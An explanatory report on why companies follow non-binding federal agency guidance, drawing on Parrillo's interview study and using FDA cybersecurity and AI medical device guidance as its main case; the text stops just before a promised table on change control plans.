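# How non-binding guidance changes what technology companies do

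## What guidance documents are and how their effect is measured

A guidance document is a published statement of how a government agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. It has no legal force of its own. US agencies address such documents to banks, advertisers, software vendors and, more recently, AI developers. Medical device manufacturers receive them from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose permission they need before they can sell many kinds of device. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, the FDA recommends how manufacturers should design devices with security in mind, what the labelling should cover and which documents to put in an application. The heading reads "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", but a commentary published that June, Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026),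 advised manufacturers to check that their practices meet the FDA's expectations. This raises the question of why a firm would pay for extra testing and paperwork to follow advice it may ignore.

### Guidance and legislative rules

The distinction between guidance and binding rules comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make policy. An agency that wants to bind companies has to make a legislative rule, usually called a regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), the agency usually publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments. It then publishes the final rule, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, and opponents can challenge it in court immediately. Once in effect, the rule binds firms, the agency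 and the courts.

The APA exempts two kinds of statement from these steps, and together they make up guidance. The standard definitions come from a 1947 manual by the Attorney General, which the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo quotes in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*. A policy statement tells the public in advance how an agency proposes to use a discretionary power, for example which violations it will pursue first. An interpretive rule tells the public what the agency takes a statute or an existing regulation to mean. Everyone agrees that a policy statement must leave the agency free to decide each case afresh, but courts disagree about whether an interpretive rule must do so too. As Parrillo reads the cases, more of them let an agency apply its interpretation as rigidly as a regulation, on the theory that the duty comes from the underlying law and the agency has only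 explained it.

Guidance can be very hard to distinguish from a binding rule. *Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso, 2010) discusses a regulation that required mine owners to report "diagnosed" cases of lung disease to the federal mine safety agency. Owners disagreed about what counted as a diagnosis, so the agency announced that an X-ray showing disease past a certain level did. In 1993 a federal appeals court accepted this as a mere clarification. Raso thinks a court could have written an equally convincing opinion the other way, since the announcement arguably held mines to a stricter standard. In a 1999 case, the workplace safety agency, OSHA, had promised fewer and lighter inspections to employers who met conditions it had no authority to impose directly. Participation was formally voluntary, but the court found the reward so large that employers effectively had no choice.

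Several other labels turn up in practice, and not all of them are legal categories:

- An FAQ is a format, like a bulletin, a circular or a letter. An answer that explains a word in a statute is an interpretive rule, and an answer about the agency's enforcement priorities is a policy statement. Neither can add a duty, as a legislative rule can.
- Enforcement discretion is an agency's announced choice not to enforce a requirement against certain products or conduct. The requirement stays on the books and the agency can change its mind. A legislative rule that grants an exemption removes the requirement until the agency amends the rule.
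- A voluntary framework is a set of recommended practices that an organisation may adopt in whole or in part. The best known in technology come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. A firm that departs from a legislative rule breaks the law. A firm that departs from a framework breaks nothing, unless a contract, a statute or another regulator has made the framework a condition of something.

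The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) defines guidance as a general statement intended to affect the future behaviour of regulated parties but not intended to have the force of law. The department acknowledges the tension between these two intentions. It requires a good-faith cost estimate for guidance because, although a non-binding document imposes no direct costs, companies may incur costs when they follow it.

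### Why agencies prefer guidance, and how much of it there is

An agency can issue or revoke guidance more quickly than a regulation, with fewer staff and less public involvement. The FDA, for example, replaced the previous version of its cybersecurity guidance after just over seven months. When the Department of Labor dropped its internal limits on guidance in 2021, it argued that they had kept it from giving the public timely advice, according to the Congressional Research Service. Guidance can also be short-lived, since a new administration can withdraw it as easily as the old one issued it.

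Parrillo cites estimates, from articles that the law professor Peter Strauss published in 1992 and 2001, that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. The estimates vary so widely because nobody has a complete collection to count. The most persistent attempt at a count comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that wants tighter limits on guidance. Its *Washington's Hidden Rulebook* (2025) lists 70,401 documents on agency websites, down from 108,023 a year earlier, mostly because the federal health insurance agency had removed documents from a database. Such counts depend partly on what agencies choose to post, and on whether the person counting treats a long manual or a set of FAQs as one document or as dozens.

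The number of guidance documents is also a poor measure of their influence. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) cites a 2018 House committee report that found at least 13,000 guidance documents issued since 2008. At least 536 of them, about 4 percent, were "significant", a label for those with large economic or policy effects. Much of the rest is routine, and a firm's willingness to follow a technical clarification is weak evidence that it would follow a costly recommendation.

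### Two complaints

Guidance draws two opposing criticisms, and the older and more prominent one is that it binds in practice. If officials apply a document as though it were a regulation, and companies are afraid to depart from it, the agency has made law without hearing from the people it affects. A federal appeals court made this criticism in 2000, in a case about air pollution monitoring: "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation".

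*How agencies make law without making law* (Caruso, 2026) describes the case of Flowline Alaska, a family firm that makes insulated pipe and bought 455 acres for a larger yard. The Army Corps of Engineers declared 200 of those acres protected waters, relying on a guidance document under which permafrost could qualify as wetland. The owner lost every appeal, and in 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Caruso writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the owner, so this is one side's account. The owner could not ignore the guidance because the Clean Water Act already restricted building on protected waters, and the guidance determined which land the restriction covered.

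A competing criticism is that guidance is weak because companies face no penalty for ignoring it. On this view, companies follow a recommendation only when it suits them, most that comply would have behaved well anyway, and the agency can then cite the document as proof that it has acted.

The complaints can be consistent with each other, because guidance does not seem to work the same way in every case. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups, and found that some firms were under overwhelming pressure to follow guidance while others felt little. A separate dispute is whether agencies issue guidance to avoid the rulemaking process. Raso looked for signs of this in how agencies time and use significant guidance, and concluded that they do not do it often. This is some evidence against the charge of bad faith, but it does not show what companies do once guidance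 is issued.

Government policy on guidance has reversed with each change of party since 2017. That year, Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred the Justice Department from issuing guidance that worked as a substitute for rules. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to post their guidance online, rescind outdated documents and adopt formal procedures for new ones. Thirty-two agencies adopted such procedures. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, and by Crews's count 22 of the 32 have since repealed their procedures. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's revocation. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025), this covers the 2019 order, though the Competitive Enterprise Institute says the online collections did not come back. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded the Biden-era policy in a one-page memo, the Department of Justice's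 *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025). But days before Trump took office, the Department of Justice's *Processes and Procedures for Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents* (2025) had made permanent the removal of earlier limits on using guidance in enforcement. That rule was still in effect in May 2026, according to an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026). The Department of Transportation restored its own first-term procedures in April 2026. Agencies have also withdrawn guidance in bulk. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rescinded 67 documents in May 2025. Walsh's *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Education and Justice departments declared that seven civil rights documents "are no longer enforceable", although guidance was never enforceable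 in its own right.

### How to show that guidance had an effect

Evidence about corporate behaviour can show either stated adoption or measured practice. Stated adoption is what a firm says it follows in a survey, a published policy or a signed attestation. Measured practice is what an outsider can observe the firm doing. For the FDA's cybersecurity document, a survey in which most manufacturers report following the recommendations would show stated adoption, while tests of the devices on sale, or records of how fast each manufacturer repairs a known flaw, would show measured practice. Evidence of stated adoption is much cheaper to collect, but companies have more reason to exaggerate it. Interviews such as Parrillo's can explain why a compliance officer feels unable to disregard guidance, but not how much the firm's conduct changed.

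Even good measurements of practice need a comparison, because practice changes for many reasons. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change over time in the group that the guidance addresses and subtracts the change in a similar group that it does not address. In an invented example, an agency advises makers of heart monitors to repair known security flaws within 30 days, and over two years the share that do so rises from 40 to 65 percent. Over the same period, the share rises from 35 to 50 percent among makers of industrial sensors, who received no such advice. The increase is 25 percentage points in the first group and 15 in the second, so the estimated effect of the guidance is 10 points. A before-and-after comparison of the heart monitor makers alone would have attributed all 25 points to the guidance.

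The estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the guidance. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the groups did not, the 10-point estimate is weak evidence of the guidance's effect.

The hardest problem is that guidance often arrives together with enforcement or new law. Since 2023, for example, a federal statute has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the software components inside. If more manufacturers now submit such lists, the statute may explain most of the increase, with the guidance supplying the details. Difference-in-differences can't separate the two effects here because the same firms came under both at once. A researcher needs firms that received guidance without enforcement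 or a new law, or a gap in time between the two.

Firms may also have been changing anyway. Agencies often write down what the better companies in an industry already do, so adoption can be high on the day of publication even if the agency has influenced no one. Customers, insurers and a well-publicised hack may also prompt the same changes. Studies can underestimate the effect of guidance too. Agencies commonly circulate drafts, and a firm that acts on a draft has already changed before a researcher starts measuring. If the sensor makers in the example copied the heart-monitor guidance, their improvement would shrink the estimate even though the guidance had worked on both groups.

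A company can also comply only on paper, by writing a policy, appointing a responsible officer and completing a checklist while its engineers work as before. An accurate count of policies or officers would then suggest a large effect. The measure has to track closely the conduct that the agency wanted to change, which in the cybersecurity case means how quickly companies repair flaws and how many they leave open.

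Researchers can also test whether a guidance document had an effect by looking at what firms do after an agency withdraws it, which has happened often since 2017. If firms soon drop the practice the document recommended, it probably influenced them. If they keep the practice, the result is harder to interpret. They may never have needed the advice, they may have already paid for the new system and see no reason to remove it, or they may expect the next administration to restore the guidance.

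## Four pressures that make firms follow guidance

The most detailed evidence on why companies follow guidance comes from an interview study that Parrillo published in 2019. He carried it out for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. He conducted 135 interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, without a fixed list of questions, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They covered eight regulatory fields: environmental protection, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, federal health programmes and banking.

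Parrillo asked well-connected members and contacts of ACUS to name people who knew about guidance from experience, interviewed those people, and asked them for more names. Of the final group, 48 percent worked in industry, 26 percent were career agency officials, 19 percent came from advocacy groups and unions, and the rest had other backgrounds. Of the 100 who did not work for an agency at the time, 58 had done so earlier. Nearly half of the interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA. Parrillo used their accounts to identify four pressures on firms, each strong in some fields and almost absent in others.

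### Pre-approval

Pre-approval requires a firm to get an agency's consent before selling a product, merging or receiving a permit. Parrillo argues that the pressure to follow guidance rises with the firm's need for the approval, its uncertainty about getting it, the cost of reapplying after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay.

All of these pressures are strong for a company seeking approval of a new drug. A manufacturer may spend $100 million on studies before the FDA decides whether their design is acceptable. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for winning approval: "first, find out what FDA wants" and "second, do it and don't argue." If a company asks in advance to depart from the guidance, the agency often replies that it can, but that the departure will be "a review issue", so the company learns whether its studies are acceptable only after paying for them. Staff at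 Public Citizen, a consumer group that monitors the FDA, agreed with the industry interviewees that the agency has great leverage before approval, but said that compliance becomes a serious problem once a product is on the market.

The threat of delay alone can make a firm follow guidance. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a wait of one or two years is enough for a competitor to get ahead. A former senior EPA official said that carmakers therefore do whatever the certifying office wants. A pulp and paper mill needs a new EPA permit every five years, but its old permit stays valid while a timely application is pending, so the mill has more freedom to argue. Pesticide makers follow the EPA's advice on safety studies closely until the agency registers a product. The pressure then ends abruptly because most registrations are permanent, and an EPA official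 said that a manufacturer can answer later requests with "thanks, we're not interested."

### Relationships with inspectors

Some agencies regularly inspect firms' books and practices, in what are called examinations. If the rules are complicated, a firm that is examined often knows that inspectors will eventually find a violation. It follows guidance to earn their trust beforehand, so that they treat the violation as an honest mistake and perhaps look less closely next time.

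Banks are Parrillo's main example. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document "was only guidance". Another interviewee, who had worked in consumer finance, said a bank would not antagonise its regulator to protect a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might for one worth $100 million.

Two statistical studies that Parrillo cites support part of this account. The first examined environmental permits in six states from 1990 to 1998 and found that companies with better enforcement records got their permits faster. The second covered 1993 to 2003 and found that the EPA inspected firms less often if they had reported their own air pollution violations. Both studies controlled for other differences between firms. But they concern companies' records of obeying the law and admitting violations, and a firm that follows optional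 advice may not earn the same reward.

Fear of annoying officials can make a firm follow guidance even when the fear is mistaken, and several interviewees thought that companies exaggerate the danger. A former senior federal official said that the FDA staff who review a company's drug applications will not know about its enforcement disputes with the agency. The general counsel of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline said that a few officials do retaliate, but fewer than companies believe. He worried more about an official who, without meaning to, "may not cut you a break" later.

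### Compliance staff

Companies often leave the decision to follow guidance to employees whose main job is dealing with the agency. Drug and device makers have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mostly by people with science or engineering backgrounds. Banks, hospitals and many other businesses have compliance officers, whose numbers grew after federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes in 1991.

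A lawyer who leads a large FDA practice told Parrillo that regulatory affairs staff see a disagreement with the agency as a failure, while lawyers see it as a normal way to reach a decision. A health care lawyer recalled lecturing to compliance officers who were surprised that anyone would question whether an agency had followed the right procedure in adopting a policy. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember any employee asking her whether the firm could disregard a guidance document.

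Small firms can pick up similar habits from their contractors. Many doctors' practices have no compliance staff but pay specialist companies to bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. These companies learn and follow the billing guidance.

The evidence for this pressure is thinner than for the other three. Companies don't have to disclose how much authority their compliance officers have, and that authority varies even between similar firms. A lawyer for appliance manufacturers also told Parrillo that he found companies' own lawyers more cautious than their compliance staff.

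### The expected cost of an enforcement case

After-the-fact enforcement means investigating or suing a firm after it has acted, rather than requiring prior approval or inspecting it regularly. How much a firm fears this depends on its chance of being caught, the cost of the proceeding even if it wins, its chance of losing, and the severity of the sanction.

Violations are likely to be detected where competitors watch each other. Appliance makers, for example, buy and test one another's products to catch cheating on energy standards. A proceeding brings legal bills, takes up senior staff's time and attracts bad publicity, although publicity matters less in some fields. Parrillo reviews studies of how share prices react to news of an investigation. When the alleged victims are customers or investors, the company loses more in market value than it will later pay in penalties and damages, about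 seven times more in accounting fraud cases. When the harm falls on outsiders, as with most pollution, the loss roughly equals those payments, so the publicity itself seems to add little to it.

Large companies can often absorb a fine, but firms most fear sanctions that remove them from their market. The Department of Health and Human Services can do this to a health care provider by excluding it from Medicare. The department excludes 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms in a typical year, and several hospitals closed soon after losing access. A provider facing that risk may settle even when the government's case is weak, and it has a strong reason to follow guidance to avoid a case altogether.

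Only four of Parrillo's interviewees mentioned judicial deference to an agency's guidance as a reason to comply, though legal scholars have argued at length over how far courts should defer. Most firms decide whether to comply long before a case could reach a judge, and the other pressures usually determine their decision.

### The decision as a formula

An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo that her company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage it would do, and weighs the result against the benefits of departing from the guidance. Her reasoning can be extended to the other pressures. Parrillo gives no formula, and the one below is a new simplification of his account. A firm follows guidance when:

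C < p × (E + q × S) + R

C is the cost of following the guidance. On the other side, p is the chance that the agency detects a departure and opens a case, E is the cost of the proceeding whatever its outcome, q is the chance of a finding against the firm, and S is the sanction. R is the value of the approval or goodwill that the firm expects to lose by departing. No term represents compliance staff, but they often make the estimates and are likely to put a high value on R.

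The invented figures below describe two firms that would face the same cost to follow the guidance. The firms differ only in how closely an agency watches them and in what they need from that agency.

| | Rarely policed firm | Examined firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the guidance (C) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of detection (p) | 1% | 90% |
| Cost of a proceeding (E) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
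| Chance of an adverse finding (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Sanction (S) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Approval or goodwill at stake (R) | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of departing | $250 | $122,500 |

The rarely policed firm ignores the guidance and the examined firm follows it. Enforcement alone would not have persuaded the examined firm, because without R its expected cost of departing from the guidance would be only $22,500. Higher fines would do little to change the rarely policed firm's decision, since a sanction ten times as large raises its expected cost only from $250 to $700. Only an extreme sanction would make up for such a low chance of detection. If the firm stood to lose a $20 million business, its expected cost would be $100,200 and it would comply.

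Real firms seldom know these numbers, and C is not always a burden. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), Parrillo told Congress he would guess that most firms want guidance most of the time, because it tells them what the agency expects before they invest. A firm that was only waiting to learn what the agency expects needs no pressure to follow the guidance.

### Workplace safety, where the pressure is weak

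If Parrillo is right, we should expect firms to often ignore guidance where all four pressures are weak. His main test case is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most private employers. Interviewees also described weak pressure to follow the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection guidance, and weak pressure on lenders that are not banks.

Employers do not need OSHA's approval to operate, and most never meet an inspector. Parrillo's interviewees put the average interval between inspections at 70 to 140 years, and it has since grown. By 2025 federal OSHA had 618 inspectors, enough to visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991, according to figures from the union federation AFL-CIO in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The chance of inspection varies, since OSHA concentrates on certain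 hazards and a company with many sites is more likely to see an inspector.

Penalties are low too. Staff at Public Citizen said fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. A safety violation is a crime only if it is wilful and kills an employee, and prosecutors had won only about twelve convictions since 1970. A former deputy head of OSHA said full-time safety specialists were rare in companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees. Firms with fewer than 500 employees provide about half of private-sector jobs.

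The interviews mostly fit the prediction. John Newquist, who had worked at OSHA for 29 years, said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed OSHA's guidance "not at all". But a union safety expert told Parrillo that "we don't have a handle on actual compliance", and an academic who had worked at the agency had seen no data on it.

The effect of guidance on large companies is harder to judge. A former deputy head of OSHA who later ran a safety consultancy said the agency's guidance had a "pretty uniform and profound" influence on his Fortune 100 clients. But a lawyer who represents employers said the most sophisticated companies know more about safety than OSHA does, and the safety director of a construction union federation said OSHA's recommended practices had little impact on big companies because they were already ahead. A large firm's practices may therefore match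 the guidance without having changed because of it.

All four pressures are weak at OSHA and strong in banking, so comparing the two cannot show which pressure matters most. Two narrower comparisons help. The first is between OSHA and the mine safety agency, which also protects workers but inspects each mine four times a year. A former employee of both agencies said that mine operators know their inspectors and receive guidance "all the time" as a normal part of business. The second is between OSHA and the EPA's pesticide office, both of which inspect rarely. A lawyer with clients before both said that the pesticide office has even less capacity to police its industry than OSHA does, yet pesticide makers work closely with it because they need its approval. Each comparison rests on one person's account, but together they suggest that either frequent inspection or pre-approval can be enough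 to make firms follow guidance.

### Deliberate coercion or the structure of the law

The law professor Robert Anthony had given a less charitable explanation in a 1992 article, which Parrillo calls the most influential work on guidance. Anthony argued that agencies often intend their guidance to be binding. In his account, an agency writes that it will decide each case on its merits, applies the document rigidly anyway, and points to the wording when someone sues. He suspected that agencies thought it "easy to fool the courts". The Cato Institute's *Unlegislated Compulsion* puts the charge more strongly, calling it "autocratic or despotic" to place obligations on citizens without the required procedure.

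Parrillo accepts that firms often have no practical choice about following guidance, but he disputes that officials intend to bind them. Congress decides whether a product needs approval and how severe the penalties are. Compliance departments grew more because of sentencing policy and the Justice Department than because of any regulator. These pressures act on a firm whatever the official who wrote the guidance intended. Most senior officials presumably know that firms face these pressures, but if that knowledge counted as an improper intent to bind, many agencies could never issue guidance.

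Interviews are weak evidence about motive, however. More than two-thirds of the interviewees were current or former agency officials, who had reason to describe their colleagues kindly. Some of what they said also supports Anthony. A former agency general counsel recalled career staff trying to get their superiors to sign guidance to commit them to a policy. Soon after the FDA issued a regulation on drug labelling in 2006, it published about twenty guidance documents, which many in the industry saw as an "end run" around the version the White House had approved. Parrillo considers this kind of rigidity the hardest to defend, because an agency that wants to close off debate on a policy should make a regulation, but he found it less often than rigidity with other causes. His argument about structure does not depend on officials' good faith, since even an official acting in bad faith would have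 little power over a firm that needed nothing from the agency and had little chance of being caught.

### Why agencies seldom grant exceptions

In principle, a firm can avoid this pressure by asking the agency for an exception. Agencies often refuse, partly because other companies want them to. A firm that has paid to follow the guidance does not want a competitor excused. Adam Kushner, who once directed civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that even if they found its penalty policy arbitrary, everyone got "equal arbitrariness". Officials also fear that Congress or the press will see an exception as a favour. A former senior EPA official said that staff sometimes tell a company that it is right but they can do nothing for it. Once one firm gets an exception, others ask for the same treatment.

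Considering a request also takes work. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes circulars that each describe one acceptable way to meet a regulation. An airline association official said that a company that prefers another way would effectively have to redo the agency's research. Officials then have to check the company's evidence, because they suspect the company is leaving something out. Offices with many cases have no time for this. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether land contains protected waters, and its field staff work from a checklist.

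Appeals rarely help. Senior officials have little time and depend on the staff whose decisions they would have to overturn, and companies worry about offending a reviewer they will meet again. One former senior FDA official publicly invited complaints about unfair treatment and received only a couple a year. Many of the agency's reviewers are scientists who do not see the legal difference between guidance and a regulation. A former FDA lawyer said he had to remind colleagues of it about twice a month.

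Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each exception in writing, publishes the explanation and applies the same reasoning to similar cases from then on. This answers the complaint about favouritism, but it makes each exception more work to grant. In 2017 ACUS drew on Parrillo's study in adopting a non-binding recommendation to agencies on the flexible use of policy statements.

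### Compliance without pressure

In *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, Ming Hsu Chen, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that Parrillo's explanation relies too much on self-interest. She asks about cases where compliance is strong even though enforcement is weak. She points to schools, which research shows "robustly complying" with federal guidance on language and sexual harassment, although the office that issues it does not litigate. She also mentions social service agencies that help immigrants when the law does not strictly require it, and environmental firms that go beyond the guidance because of their reputations. In her view, people often cooperate because they respect an agency or share its aims.

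Some of Chen's examples fit the four pressures better than she allows. Schools receive federal money that the government can legally withdraw, even if it rarely does. A concern for reputation can also be self-interested, though the share-price studies suggest that polluters lose little market value beyond their legal costs. Her strongest evidence is that some cities refuse to help enforce federal immigration policy even though they risk losing federal funds, which is hard to explain without the cities' own values.

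Parrillo's interviews contain some evidence of such motives too. The Fortune 500 general counsel said her company's operations staff believed that "when the government tells you to do something, you do it". Organisations that certify organic farms follow the Agriculture Department's guidance partly because they see the integrity of organic food as a shared cause. The formula omits such beliefs, so it will underestimate compliance where they are common. Most of Chen's cases involve public bodies and charities, and it is unclear how far they apply to a company facing a large bill.

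Parrillo's method may also have missed some of these cases. He started with people well connected to federal agencies and then interviewed others they recommended, who would tend to be specialists in regulation. Nobody was likely to recommend a small manufacturer that had never heard of a guidance document. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for the online law journal Jotwell, notes that interviews like these cannot show how common a practice is, though he finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience say it is widespread. The lawyers and former officials were also often describing other people's companies, and a compliance officer's account of her own firm is evidence only of stated adoption.

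## FDA guidance on medical software

Parrillo's interviewees described the pressure of pre-approval from memory. Researchers can check their account in the case of medical software by counting what appears in the summaries the FDA publishes of devices it allows on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. Most came through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device goes through the slower De Novo route, and high-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

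The length of an FDA review is hard to predict. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 such devices they found for 2024. The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request, but individual reviews took from 23 to 887 days.

### One submission

The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance lists what a company should include in its application to sell, for example, an infusion pump that connects to a hospital's network. The company should supply diagrams of the system, a list of its software components, and a threat model, which describes how an attacker might get into the pump and what could follow. It should also report on penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. The report should say who the testers were, how independent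 they were of the developers, how long they spent and what they found. If the company plans to fix a flaw in a later release, it should give a timetable and say whether pumps already sold will get the fix.

The company may take another approach if it still satisfies the law, but in practice FDA reviewers ask about gaps in the file. For *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity Into the Premarket Review*, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, interviewed reviewers and examined the files on 22 networked devices that the FDA had cleared or approved in 2016. Reviewers used the 2014 version of the guidance as "general principles" and often asked for more information when the cybersecurity documents were thin. They also applied lessons from one file to the next, so after finding a threat in one company's cardiac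 device, they checked for it in similar devices from its competitors.

Manufacturers almost always answered the questions well enough to pass review. This fits Parrillo's account, but the 22 files were not a representative sample, and all of them were successful. They cannot show how many companies gave up or how much time the questions added.

A company that wants to argue for a different method can ask for a meeting before it applies. A former senior official whom Parrillo interviewed said that FDA staff always follow the published guidance in these meetings, with some latitude in how they interpret it. Another former official said that companies have so much money in a product that they will not depart from guidance without a "gold-plated assurance" that the FDA will accept the alternative. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance, with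 almost no exceptions.

The HHS inspector general recommended adding cybersecurity to the FDA's "Refuse-To-Accept" checklists, which staff use to screen out incomplete submissions before the main review. The FDA agreed, and the inspector general recorded the change as complete in February 2020. From then on, a company that left out documents described only in non-binding guidance risked having its application refused before the main review.

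The pressure seems to weaken once a device is on sale. Almarie and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were described as having capabilities beyond their FDA-cleared uses.

### When Congress made part of the guidance law

The FDA issued its first final guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions in 2014 and a companion on devices already in use in 2016. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. It requires applicants to submit a plan for addressing security flaws and a list of software components, and to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

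The FDA replaced the 2014 guidance in September 2023. In June 2025 the FDA updated it again and added its reading of section 524B. The version of February 2026 made only minor changes, mainly to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems, according to DLA Piper (2026). The statute has given only some of the recommendations legal force:

| | Cyber device that needs FDA authorisation | Other device with software |
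|---|---|---|
| Plan for handling flaws found after sale | Required by statute | Recommended |
| List of software components | Required by statute | Recommended |
| Details of the plan, such as responsible staff and repair timetable | Recommended | Recommended |
| Report on penetration testing | Recommended | Recommended |

The recommendations still matter for cyber devices because the statute is vague. For example, it requires companies to address flaws "in a reasonable time", and companies learn from the guidance what kind of timetable the FDA hopes to see. The statute also lets the agency decide what information an applicant must provide to show compliance, so a reviewer who asks for a document now has a stronger legal basis than in 2016.

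The FDA also uses the guidance to say which devices the law covers. It considers a device to have the "ability to connect to the internet" even if the connection is unintentional. A company that disagrees could challenge this in court, but its product would probably stay off the market in the meantime.

The guidance also covers exempt devices, which companies can sell without any submission. Section 524B does not apply to these devices, and FDA reviewers do not examine them. A researcher could compare how quickly makers of exempt and non-exempt devices repair known flaws, before and after each version of the guidance. That would come closer to isolating the effect of pre-approval, although exempt devices tend to carry less risk and their makers may have less reason to invest in security.

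### Approval times before and after guidance

Ariel Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, produced the best numbers on what FDA guidance does. She combined 30 years of FDA records on new types of device, such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants, with financial data on the companies that made them. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports her finding that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about 34 percent longer than the second, or a little over seven months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs the first company at least 7 percent of the revenue it can expect over the product's life.

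The trouble was that neither applicants nor reviewers knew which tests and clinical data would be enough. She found little sign that reviewers were struggling with the technology itself. For nine types of device, she compared approval times before and after the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. Approval times for later applicants were about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, shorter, which implies a fall from roughly 15 months to nine.

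Nine device types is a small sample, and the timing of guidance is not random. The FDA is more likely to write guidance after reviewers have handled several applications, and that experience would speed up later reviews even without guidance. Stern also compared periods with and without guidance, so her result does not show how much longer a company waits if it ignores guidance that already exists. Her result does support Parrillo's point that many companies want guidance. If a six-month delay costs a company several percent of a product's revenue, the company has good reason to do extra paperwork to avoid it, whatever it thinks of the recommendations.

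Most of Stern's devices were also physical products that went through the most demanding form of review. The saving may be smaller for software that goes through a five-month 510(k) review.

Haeder and Yackee (2020), in *Policies that Bind*, surveyed people about 41 FDA policies, of which the agency had made 20 through notice and comment and 21 through guidance. This comparison can show whether people who know the two processes think they differ, but not whether companies changed their products. Their main conclusion was that the field needs more quantitative research.

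### Cybersecurity in device summaries

In *Cybersecurity Features of Digital Medical Devices*, Stern, Gordon and colleagues (2019) searched the FDA's public product summaries for software and cybersecurity content and tracked how often each appeared over time. A later review, *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, reports that only 2.13 percent of devices had a description of their cybersecurity features as of 2016, two years after the first premarket guidance. Almarie and colleagues found that 54.2 percent of summaries for AI devices authorised in 2024 mentioned cybersecurity.

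Crediting the guidance with the whole increase would be wrong. The 2016 figure covers medical devices in general, many of which have no software, while the 2024 figure covers only devices that use machine learning. Section 524B also took effect in between.

Summaries are also a poor guide to what companies actually submit. In 2016, almost no summaries mentioned cybersecurity, but HHS OIG found that reviewers were asking for security documents and getting them. By 2024 the law required such documents for many AI devices, yet nearly half of the summaries did not mention cybersecurity. The low figures are therefore better evidence of what the public can see than of whether companies follow the guidance. Neither the summaries nor the submissions show how well a device withstands an attack.

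### Plans for changing AI devices

The FDA's guidance on changes to AI devices offers companies an optional benefit. The agency normally expects a device to stay much the same after it is evaluated, so a significant change can require a new submission. This is a problem for AI devices because developers often want to retrain their models on new data. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes its intended changes in advance and explains how it will test each one. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

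*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes one such update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease. The developers' plan required the new version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on test data from patients whose records they had not used in training. They also had to check that it did no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients. They took the structure of the testing protocol from the FDA's guidance.

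Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Their results appear below with two narrower counts. Eglovitch (2026) reported their figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The count for 2025 comes from *2025 Year in Review* by Innolitics, a consultancy.

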